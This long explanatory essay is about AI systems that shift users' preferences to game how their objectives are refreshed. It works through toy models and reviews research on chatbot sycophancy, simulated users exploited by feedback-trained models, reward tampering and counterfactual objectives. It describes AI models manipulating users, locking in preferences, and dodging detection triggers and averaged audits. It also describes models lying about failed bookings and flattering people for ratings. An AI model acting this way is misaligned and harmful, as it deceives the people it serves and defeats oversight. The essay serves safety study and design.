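If known dates are the problem, the designer could make them random. Suppose a refresh happens at each step with probability p, for an average wait of 1/p steps. Influence wears off after one step, so the AI must keep influencing Bob until the refresh happens, which loses it 110/p on average instead of 110. The new anchor also lasts 1/p steps on average, which gains it 90/p. An AI that counts gains and losses only until the following refresh therefore loses 20/p on average. With an average interval of ten steps, it loses 200, compared with a gain of 790 when refreshes come exactly every ten steps.

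An AI that counts one more period finds influence worthwhile again, because it gains the extra 90/p without giving up anything more and ends up 700 points ahead. Randomness does more to deter an AI that plans a fixed distance ahead. With p = 0.1, such an AI finds influence worthwhile only if it looks at least 14 steps ahead, compared with three when it knows the date.

All of this depends on Bob recovering quickly. The next table keeps p at 0.1 and the AI's sum at two periods, and varies how long Bob stays influenced after each exposure.

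| One exposure lasts | Average cost of keeping Bob influenced until the refresh | AI's gain with a random date | AI's gain with a known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1,100 | −200 | 790 |
| 2 steps | 579 | 321 | 790 |
| 5 steps | 269 | 631 | 790 |
| For good | 110 | 790 | 790 |

If the effect lasts just two steps, the random date no longer deters this AI. If a single exposure changes Bob for good, the AI can influence him at any time and wait for the date, so hiding the date achieves nothing. Random dates are therefore much more useful against moods and passing enthusiasms than against changes of belief or habit.

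Random refreshes also make the anchor staler. With a refresh exactly every ten steps, the anchor is 4.5 steps old on average. With random refreshes at the same average rate, it is 9 steps old on average, because long gaps contain more steps than short ones. To get back to 4.5, the designer would have to ask nearly twice as often. The designer could avoid very long gaps by picking one random step within each block of ten. But the longer a block goes without a refresh, the more confident the AI can be that one is about to happen.

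### Letting an event decide

A third option is to refresh after a particular event, most obviously a sign that the person has changed, such as a run of choices that the stored preferences fail to predict. This avoids asking again when nothing has changed, and it would suit the participants in the kidney survey whose answers became harder to predict over time.

But it has the same weakness as updating after a correction, because the AI can cause the change. One exposure sets off a refresh, and the AI loses 110 points but gains 90 more at every step from then on, without waiting for a scheduled date. The trigger works fastest when the designer should most distrust the answer. An AI trying to keep the old anchor could also avoid setting off the trigger by offering Bob only choices on which his old and new preferences agree, so that nobody would notice a change and ask him again.

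It is safer to ask again after events that the AI cannot bring about, such as a birthday, a new job or a diagnosis that a doctor reports. A request from Bob himself is less safe, because an AI that has already influenced him can expect him to make one, although denying it would seem disrespectful. If Bob's choices shift sharply within a few days, a designer could also keep the old anchor until someone else has looked at what the AI was showing him.

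### When the person confirms the old answer

None of these timing rules helps if Bob is already influenced when the first anchor is set. The AI keeps him that way, so he gives the same answer at every refresh. Over 100 steps with K = 10, there are nine refreshes, and the AI collects 10,000 points without needing to prepare him for a question.

Carroll and colleagues object to periodic retraining because a person who is already locked in may express a preference for staying as they are. Asking influenced Bob at every step would make no difference either, because the AI's behaviour between the questions keeps him influenced and his answers only reflect the result.

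A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether people kept their preferences freely or an AI locked them in, since locked-in users would also say that their old statement still held. The 92% in *PRISM-X* most likely reflects fairly general wishes that people had no reason to give up, and nothing in the study suggests that an AI had locked them in. To be sure, a designer needs to know what people would say after some time away from the system, or what similar people who never used it say.

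### Pauses before the question

Time away, like a break between sessions, is also the most effective safeguard in Bob's case. If the AI must do nothing for one step before each refresh, Bob is always in his natural state when the designer asks. This removes the AI's reason to shift his preferences before a refresh and ends any lock-in.

The pause has to last as long as the influence does. Say that an influenced Bob has a 50% chance of recovering at each idle step. After m idle steps, the AI's gain over two periods is

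$$90K \times 0.5^m - 110$$

With K = 10, the AI still gains 2.5 points if the pause is three steps long, but it loses points if the pause is four. With K = 100, the pause has to be seven steps long to produce a loss. A tenfold increase in the period adds only three steps to the required pause, so a designer who asks rarely can easily make the pause longer than the minimum. If Bob never recovers, the AI gains however long the pause is.

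Pauses are more of a problem in practice than in the model, where natural Bob would rather see nothing anyway. Someone who relies on a therapy chatbot could suffer during a week without it. Someone who misses an entertainment app may want it more after three days than after three months, just as a hungry Alice gives a different answer about food. A designer could switch off only the relevant part of the service, or replace it with a plain version, but would then have to decide what counts as plain. Someone other than the AI would also need to enforce the pause, because the AI would lose 200 points for every idle step while influenced Bob's preferences set its score.

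### Waiting for a second answer

A waiting period can also come after the question. The designer asks, waits, asks again, and changes the anchor only if the two answers match. This filters out noise well. If a person gives an unrepresentative answer 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%.

Requiring two matching answers is much less effective against an AI that influences Bob deliberately. Under natural Bob's anchor, the AI needs a second exposure, which reduces its gain from 90K − 110 to 90K − 220, or from 790 points to 680 when K = 10. The designer would have to require nine matching answers, each at a separate step, to make influencing Bob a net loss for the AI. A person who had honestly changed his mind would then wait almost a whole period for the change to take effect. If one exposure changes Bob permanently, extra questions don't reduce the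 AI's gain.

Unannounced follow-up questions work better than announced ones because the AI has to keep Bob influenced throughout the wait, not only on two known occasions. Random dates help for the same reason.

### Who does the asking

An AI that asks its user about their preferences can affect the answers without changing the preferences, through its choice of wording, timing and examples. It might also do this unintentionally. In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues analysed turn by turn, a more flattering reply from the model tended to precede a more flattering message from the person, and vice versa. Both effects were small, but they suggest that if a flattering assistant interviewed its user, what it recorded as the user's opinion would partly reflect its own flattery.

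Having someone else ask removes this problem. The interviewer could be a person or a separate system, as long as it doesn't benefit from any particular answer and the AI under review cannot see or edit the questions. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute if the developer had trained both copies to raise the same score.

A separate interviewer does not help by itself when the AI has changed the person's preferences. If the AI has influenced Bob to want conspiracy theories, he will sincerely tell even a neutral interviewer that he wants them. To deal with this, the interviewer would also need to see what the AI has been showing him, especially in the last steps before each refresh, and be able to keep the old anchor or order a pause. Similarly, some psychiatric directives do not expire while the person is incapable.

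A penalty could support this, but it must grow with the interval. If inspectors catch half of all attempts, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 1,580 points with K = 10, and 3,380 with K = 20, to stop attempts from being worthwhile over two periods. The inspectors must also look for the right behaviour. In Europe, strict fiscal rules seem to have led incumbents to cut taxes before elections instead of raising spending. Similarly, an AI that loses points for showing Bob conspiracy theories on the day before a refresh might find another way to make him believe them by the morning.

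## Language models retrained on their users' feedback

A company that runs a chatbot can refresh its anchor without formally asking anyone what they prefer. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and the company may train the next version on those ratings. By the time it collects another batch of ratings, the people giving them have spent weeks or months talking to the model that the last batch helped produce.

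### Where the anchor sits in the loop

In one round, the company collects ratings, fits a reward model to them, trains a new version to earn high predicted ratings and releases it. The judgement that sets the model's score changes along the way:

| Stage | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|
| Collecting ratings | each user's, just after reading a reply |
| Fitting the reward model | a blend of all the raters, over the whole collection period |
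| Training the new version | the same blend, now frozen |
| After release | still the same blend, which gets older until the next round |
| Collecting ratings again | that of people who have been using the new version |

The anchor depends on both the date the ratings are collected and the point in a conversation when people give them. This is why Carroll and colleagues compare a reward model learned once, before any reply has affected the user, to the initial-reward objective, but compare ratings given after the response to final-reward scoring. Collecting a rating after every reply and adding the ratings up would be close to real-time scoring.

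If Bob gives his rating after seeing a conspiracy theory, the rating reflects preferences the theory has already influenced, so a reward model fitted to such ratings favours showing the theory. Freezing that reward model doesn't help, because it will keep favouring conspiracy theories for every user like Bob who opens the app before being influenced. A permanent anchor protects Bob only if someone recorded his preferences before the reply could change them.

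Ordinary chatbot training, where paid raters compare finished replies, is comparable to final-reward scoring only under strong assumptions. Carroll and colleagues treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as a step that could change the reader's mind, and assume that raters return to the same frame of mind before each reply. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. Without such assumptions, the reward model mixes the preferences of many people in different frames of mind, with weights that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, the mixture across people amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. They doubt that such a mixture would properly balance a person's earlier and later selves.

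The mix of raters can also change between rounds without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users like flattery and 40 dislike it, and an update that makes the chatbot more flattering drives away 20 of the 40. In the next round, 60 of the remaining 80 users like flattery, so support for it has risen from 60% to 75%.

Retraining on user feedback gives a model no incentive to shift its users' preferences before the next round. The model's training ends before users start rating it, so their ratings affect only its successor's training, unless reward carries over from one round to another, as it can between episodes. To demonstrate pre-refresh shifting, a study would have to show that a model changed what people wanted and that training had rewarded it for the effect on a later anchor.

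### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a round of retraining that went wrong. Since putting its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks. The update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

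The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

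An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 6 and a flattering one at 4, while users' ratings score them at 5 and 9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 5.9 to 4.5. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 6.0 to 5.6. The model starts to favour the flattering reply once the ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the users' taste for flattery hasn't changed.

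The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured whether people liked the replies, which was much the same kind of judgement the training had relied on, so it was unlikely to reveal that this judgement was a poor guide.

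This is evidence that training rewarded the wrong thing, which could happen without the model changing anyone's preferences. OpenAI's account does not compare long-time users with new ones, so it cannot show whether months with earlier versions had made people like flattery more. OpenAI is also tentative about the cause, since it released several changes together and reports no separate result for the ratings.

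In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help where people enjoy flattery at first and later regret it. But by the time people report their long-term satisfaction, the model has had more time to change what satisfies them.

### Training on simulated users

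Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had run a similar loop in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used a training method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the new version held more conversations and the researchers trained it again on the new ratings. Other language models played the users in four settings:

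| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | supporting a user's harmful wish, such as taking drugs | encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | hiding the fact that the booking had failed | claim that it had succeeded, or put the user off travelling |
| Advice | getting an undecided user to try something harmful, which they then enjoyed | leave out the drawbacks |
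| Politics | agreeing with the user | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in the advice setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The users of a therapy chatbot would probably not all reward it for supporting a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with most users giving sensible ratings and a minority giving exploitable ones. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from information about their backgrounds. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

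A model trained on a single reward signal that pools everybody's ratings can still treat each user differently. This makes user ratings riskier than ratings from paid staff. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. It has much more information about a user, from their messages and stored history. OpenAI found that memory had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

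The damage was also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the retrained models often scored no worse than the original, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

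In the therapy, booking and politics settings, the model games its ratings. The simulated users want the same things throughout, and the model learns what pleases or deceives them. The advice setting is closer to Bob's case. The model's first reply affects whether the user tries the harmful thing, and enjoying it leads the user to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model is changing the user who rates it, as an AI does under real-time scoring. But Williams and colleagues scripted the users to enjoy the experience, and they call the setting unrealistic. Each conversation also starts from a situation written in advance, so no user brings a changed taste to the next round of training. The model gains from the change within a two-turn conversation, and the experiment does not test whether it would change people's preferences before a refresh.

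Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which give a model more time to influence the user. They saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, but the training was unstable, which they attribute to their method. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve.

The experiment used simulated users, partly because deploying such models on people would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which involved real people and found that training on human ratings can produce models that mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update was a later, milder case in a widely used product. Ratings from real users had probably made the model more agreeable, and the standard tests had missed the change, but OpenAI reported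 nothing like the targeted lying in the simulations.

### Diversity around new releases

Neither the simulations nor OpenAI's account follows real people from one release to the next. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models and their users reinforce each other's views over successive versions. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas comes to dominate a whole population while the alternatives fade. This is broader than one person being locked in to anchored preferences.

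They begin with a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person makes their own measurements and also consults the AI, whose estimate is based on what all the people believe. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as their own, the group settles on a false answer whenever

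$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is how much of the AI's confidence returns to it after one trip through the users. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, only a quarter returns, so the echo fades and the measurements outweigh it. With both weights at 0.2, the echo quadruples with each trip. The boundary between fading and growing is where both weights are 0.1, which is little trust, although people may give the AI's view less weight as the group behind it grows.

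Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 language-model agents that held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", another language model that summarised the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of views. In one run, opinions that began split between two camps were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. The authority had no reward to maximise, so a feedback loop can narrow opinion even without an incentive to influence anyone. However, the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that might have corrected them.

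To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year, from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages tended to be. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

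Over the year, this diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Stronger evidence for a feedback loop comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of the same model. Other influences on what people talk about, such as the news or the mix of users, normally change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. At the last switch, between versions of GPT-3.5, the change was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and one of the other four showed an upward turn.

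A change in who was using the site could also produce a bend. To check this, Qiu and colleagues compared each of the most active 1% of users before and after the switches, a sample of 181 to 272 people depending on the measure. Diversity fell on all six measures, but only two falls were significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. Neither is significant after the simplest correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. That correction is overly strict when the measures overlap as much as these do, but the evidence is still weak.

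The WildChat results are correlations. Qiu and colleagues call them early-stage evidence and are not certain why diversity fell after the switches. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and people may have found out what it was good at and asked for more of that. People can also write about fewer moral topics without changing their moral views. The data don't measure what training rewarded, so they cannot show pre-refresh shifting either. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the replies some users see.

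### Targets that a company writes down

Developers also use standards other than ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish documents about how their models should behave. Such a document anchors a model to what the company had decided by a certain date, and only indirectly to what any user wants.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and later released a revised version into the public domain so that anyone could adapt it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises. The update also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance written for older models that did not reason before answering.

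According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company tends to revise the Spec after events such as a public complaint, a problem in testing, a change of policy or a new product. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of staff have written parts of the text, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and organised efforts to gather what OpenAI calls democratic inputs, but staff decide which suggestions to adopt. The company attributes many changes since 2024 to public feedback. In March 2026 it said it was also investing in "collective alignment", its name for giving the public more say in how models behave.

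The Model Spec leaves room for what an individual user wants, but some parts of it give way more easily than others:

| Guidance | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | tone and style | hints in the conversation |
| User-level defaults | truthfulness and objectivity | an explicit instruction |
| Hard rules | no help with making a bomb | a revision by OpenAI |

In effect, these are three refresh rules. The model's tone can follow the user from one message to the next, while its commitment to facts stays fixed until someone openly asks for something else. OpenAI justifies the second rule by saying that such defaults should not drift quietly. If Bob slides towards conspiracy theories over several weeks, his changing mood alone should not lead the model to present them as true. The rule protects him less once he has been influenced, because he can then ask the model outright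 to present them that way.

Anthropic published its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. It sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and treats it as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. The company published the text partly to get useful feedback. The acknowledgements list outside reviewers as well as colleagues, and the list of authors includes "several Claude models". By contrast, OpenAI's description of who contributes to the Model Spec mentions only people.

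It is sensible to consult a model about such a text, because the model will have to apply the wording and may notice passages that conflict or that it would misread. But a model that helps write the standard for its successors can affect the next anchor directly, without first changing what any person wants. The author list alone doesn't show how much the Claude models contributed, and their inclusion is no evidence that they tried to make the standard easier to meet. A company could reduce the risk by publishing the models' suggestions and which ones people accepted.

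A written standard can also move towards a model's behaviour even if the model didn't help write it. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model to behave inconsistently with the Model Spec, but it may respond by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right. For example, one section told earlier models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do through training. It would be more worrying if staff relaxed a rule because they had got used to a model that broke it. OpenAI also aims to keep the Spec no more than about three months ahead of how its models currently behave.

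Published versions at least make such changes visible, because anyone can compare the latest text with the first. A company that trains on ratings may have nothing comparable unless it keeps its old ratings and reward models. However, publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but this did not prevent the release because OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy.

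OpenAI has since published a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible, and its newer models comply more often than its older ones. The company believes most of the improvement is genuine, but it attributes a small part to scoring older models by more recent policies. It could remove that part by scoring each model against the Spec in force at its release, but then the tests would differ between models.

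## Anchoring to what the person would have wanted without the agent

An AI can profit from a refresh only if its actions can change the new anchor. A designer could therefore let the anchor move with time but not with anything the AI does. For each step, the designer estimates what the person would have wanted by then if the AI had followed some fixed, harmless policy from the start, and scores the AI's actual behaviour by those preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective. Their harmless policy is to do nothing, written π_noop, and the AI maximises the expected value of

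$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first factor is the chance that the person would be in state θ at step t if the AI had done nothing. The AI's real actions affect the second factor but not the first.

If Bob starts out natural, he would have stayed natural without the AI. Natural Bob's scores therefore apply at every step, and each influence action loses 110 points, just as under the deployment anchor. (The calculations about Bob in this section extend the published example.) But if a friend turns Bob into a lasting believer at step 5, and would have done so whatever the AI did, the anchor changes at that step, with no lag and no need to ask Bob anything.

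The incentive to shift Bob just before a refresh disappears. With two periods of ten steps, the AI's totals are:

| What the AI does | New anchor is what Bob wants at the refresh | New anchor is what he would have wanted without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Bob alone | 200 | 200 |
| Influences him on the last step before the refresh and from then on | 990 | −1,010 |

The first exposure costs 110 points either way. In the right-hand column it gains nothing, because natural Bob's scores still apply after the refresh.

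Lock-in nearly disappears too. If Bob starts out influenced, he would have recovered by step 1 without the AI, so his influenced preferences count only at step 0. The AI shows him one more conspiracy theory, earning 100 points, and then stops. Bob therefore returns to his natural preferences at step 2 instead of step 1. That still counts as an influence incentive under the definition, but with the deployment anchor the AI would have kept him a believer for as long as it ran.

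The formula works less well when chance affects what a person would come to want. Suppose 40% of people like Bob would become lasting believers on their own. The formula then gives influenced Bob's scores a weight of 40% for every one of them. That exceeds the threshold of about 35% above which influencing Bob scores higher under an averaged anchor, so the AI shows conspiracy theories to everybody, including the 60% who would never have wanted them. If the share were 30%, the AI would show them to nobody, including those who would have become believers on their own. To avoid this, the designer has to account for what happened to each person for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as whether this particular Bob met the persuasive friend.

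### Changing the person to satisfy the anchor

The AI cannot affect the preferences it is held to under this anchor, but it can still gain by changing people to satisfy them. Without his assistant, Derek would never have pursued poetry and would have kept his ambition. The assistant is therefore still held to the ambitious Derek's preferences, and it pushes him into a life he hates, as it does under the deployment anchor. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem with clickbait, because a user who never saw any would not have become disillusioned with it.

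The kitchen robot behaves better with this anchor. The human would have picked up the onion if the robot had stayed out of the way, so the anchor soon includes a preference for onions, and the robot no longer has a reason to protect the old preference for plates.

A stricter version permits only policies that leave the person's preferences on exactly their natural course, and scores them in real time. This rules out what happened to Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy it permits is to do nothing. A tutor under this rule could not teach anything that changed what a pupil enjoys.

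### Learning that the agent cannot steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied the more general problem of an agent that acts while still learning what to optimise. Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, while medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can score higher by asking the mother, which amounts to choosing the answer instead of learning it.

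A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, and *unriggable* if every policy leads to the same expectation. To be *uninfluenceable*, a process must meet a stronger condition. Facts about the world must settle the reward function, or at least its probabilities, so that the agent's actions can only reveal them. For a reward function R, a complete history of actions and observations h, and possible worlds μ, the condition is

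$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The history can affect the agent's conclusion about R only by providing evidence about which world the agent is in. For example, if the child knows that the parents favour the same career but not which one, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled.

The weaker property still allows abuse. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The agent still has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But it can now earn its point by losing, which is much easier. An AI with many users could do something similar by persuading one user to believe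 in conspiracy theories for each user it talked out of them. The share of believers would stay the same, so an audit of averages would not detect the changes.

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would have been better by both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process produces sacrifices like this for some relabelling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

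They explain their remedy with the example of an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. This corresponds to the deployment anchor. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own, much as an AI can prepare Bob for a scheduled question. Under the third instruction, the agent must maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

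The designer takes any learning process and chooses a default policy. For each possible world, the designer works out which reward function the process would have produced under that policy, and the agent maximises that function. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could collect money or a stethoscope, or first walk to a parent to ask which it should collect. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

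| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the agent does not know which | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

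In the second case, the standard agent can predict the answer and scores higher by its own measure if nobody gives that answer. An AI that delays a refresh because it expects an inconvenient reply has the same incentive. The counterfactual agent lacks this incentive because the answer already counts whether or not it asks. But its higher scores in the table partly result from the set-up, because its default policy also defines the correct answer.

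### Two worlds in one model

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for reward functions that a user updates over time. The agent models both the actual world, where it chooses the actions, and a hypothetical world, where a fixed safe policy chooses them. Its reward comes from applying the reward function from the hypothetical world to the state of the actual world.

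In one example, a robot should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects everything. The counterfactual agent predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function if the agent had followed a safe policy of going to the user and staying there, so it collects diamonds.

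Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has at most one reason to affect its actual reward function, which is to learn more about the counterfactual one. The result rests on three assumptions:

- the reward function does not itself affect the world,
- it provides no information about how the world will develop,
- the reward at each step depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function then in force.

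The first assumption is reasonable for a file on a computer but not for a person's preferences. People act on what they want, so an AI whose score depends on what Bob does can still have a reason to change what he wants, even if he no longer sets the standard. The remaining reason, to learn more, can also lead the AI to cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. An AI trying to work out what Bob would have wanted might go through his old messages.

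A more direct way to make learning uninfluenceable is to have the agent infer the person's true preferences from all the evidence. The designer then has to specify in advance how likely people are to give each answer, including after manipulation. The counterfactual method avoids the need to specify this if the agent can learn how people's preferences develop, and if those preferences develop by the same mechanisms with and without the agent.

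### Penalising departures from two baselines

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the DR-MDP researchers, tried to estimate such a baseline. It simulated users whose tastes, like the items recommended to them, were directions on a circle. Users enjoyed an item more the closer its direction was to their own. Their tastes started at around 130°, and they tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Their choices were most predictable when their tastes were around 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement there.

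The experimenters wanted to know how tastes would develop without a recommender's influence. Ideally, they would have observed people who could see all the content and fully control their own development, but no such people exist, so they used a recommender that picked content at random. With random content, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon instead drove them strongly towards 270°, and a myopic one, which maximised only immediate engagement, drove them there less strongly.

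The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of three scores for the same content, with equal weights. One used the user's current tastes, one the initial tastes, and one the tastes the user would have had under the random recommender. These were the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, when the experimenters used the true rules of the simulation for both training and scoring:

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
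|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, but its content suited both the users' original tastes and the ones they would have developed without the recommender. It had the highest sum, as expected, because it had maximised that sum. The more useful result is that the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored below zero on both baselines but got the most engagement, so it would have looked the best if only engagement had been measured.

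The initial-tastes baseline penalises any change, including the drift towards 80° that would have happened anyway. The random-recommender baseline allows that drift, but it penalised the ordinary long-horizon recommender more heavily. This is consistent with the angles, since 270° is 140° away from where users started and 170° away from where they were heading. The experimenters did not train a recommender with each penalty separately, so the results do not show which penalty had more effect.

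Real-time scoring, one of the three scores, still rewards the recommender for satisfying tastes it has changed. But turning natural Bob into a permanent believer would raise the recommender's total score only if real-time scoring made up more than 55% of it, and in an equal mix it makes up a third.

In practice, nobody knows the rules by which tastes change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to learn them from 7,500 simulated ten-step histories. The network estimated a user's initial tastes from their choices, then simulated how those tastes would have developed under another recommender. This required an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, but a moderately wrong assumption made the results only slightly worse.

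Penalised training inside this learned simulation still worked. By the true rules, the long-horizon recommender had a total score of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly by total score, but it overestimated the harmful, unpenalised one on the measure meant to reveal the harm. Judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, that recommender scored +1.48 in the learned model, when the true figure was −1.83. The network also had more data close to the baseline than most companies would have, because in half of the histories an earlier recommender had shown the random selection 80% of the time.

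### Removing the route through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the AI's reward for changing people's preferences, without penalising the changes themselves. An action can raise the AI's score by several causal routes. For example, a good recommendation might satisfy a user today, make her more loyal to the service, and make her tastes easier to predict. The designer decides which route the AI should not exploit. When the AI compares actions, it calculates their future rewards as if the part of the world on that route had followed its default course.

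Farquhar and colleagues call that part *delicate*. It is hard to write a good reward for, and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path by a river. Pushing the person in opens the path and earns 10 points, while the long way round earns 1. If the agent calculates its rewards as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

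The designer can take the default course from a trusted policy, from a rule about how the delicate part usually changes, or by freezing that part where it is. Freezing a person's preferences at deployment gives the deployment anchor, so that anchor is a special case of anchoring to a default course.

The result depends heavily on when the default course begins. In their general method, Farquhar and colleagues start it from the actual situation at each new decision. Natural Bob is safe either way. But if Bob is already influenced, he judges the current step and awards 100 points for another conspiracy theory. He is still influenced at the next step, so the calculation starts again from there and gives the same result. The AI therefore keeps him a believer indefinitely without ever planning to. If the default course starts at deployment instead, the AI stops after one exposure.

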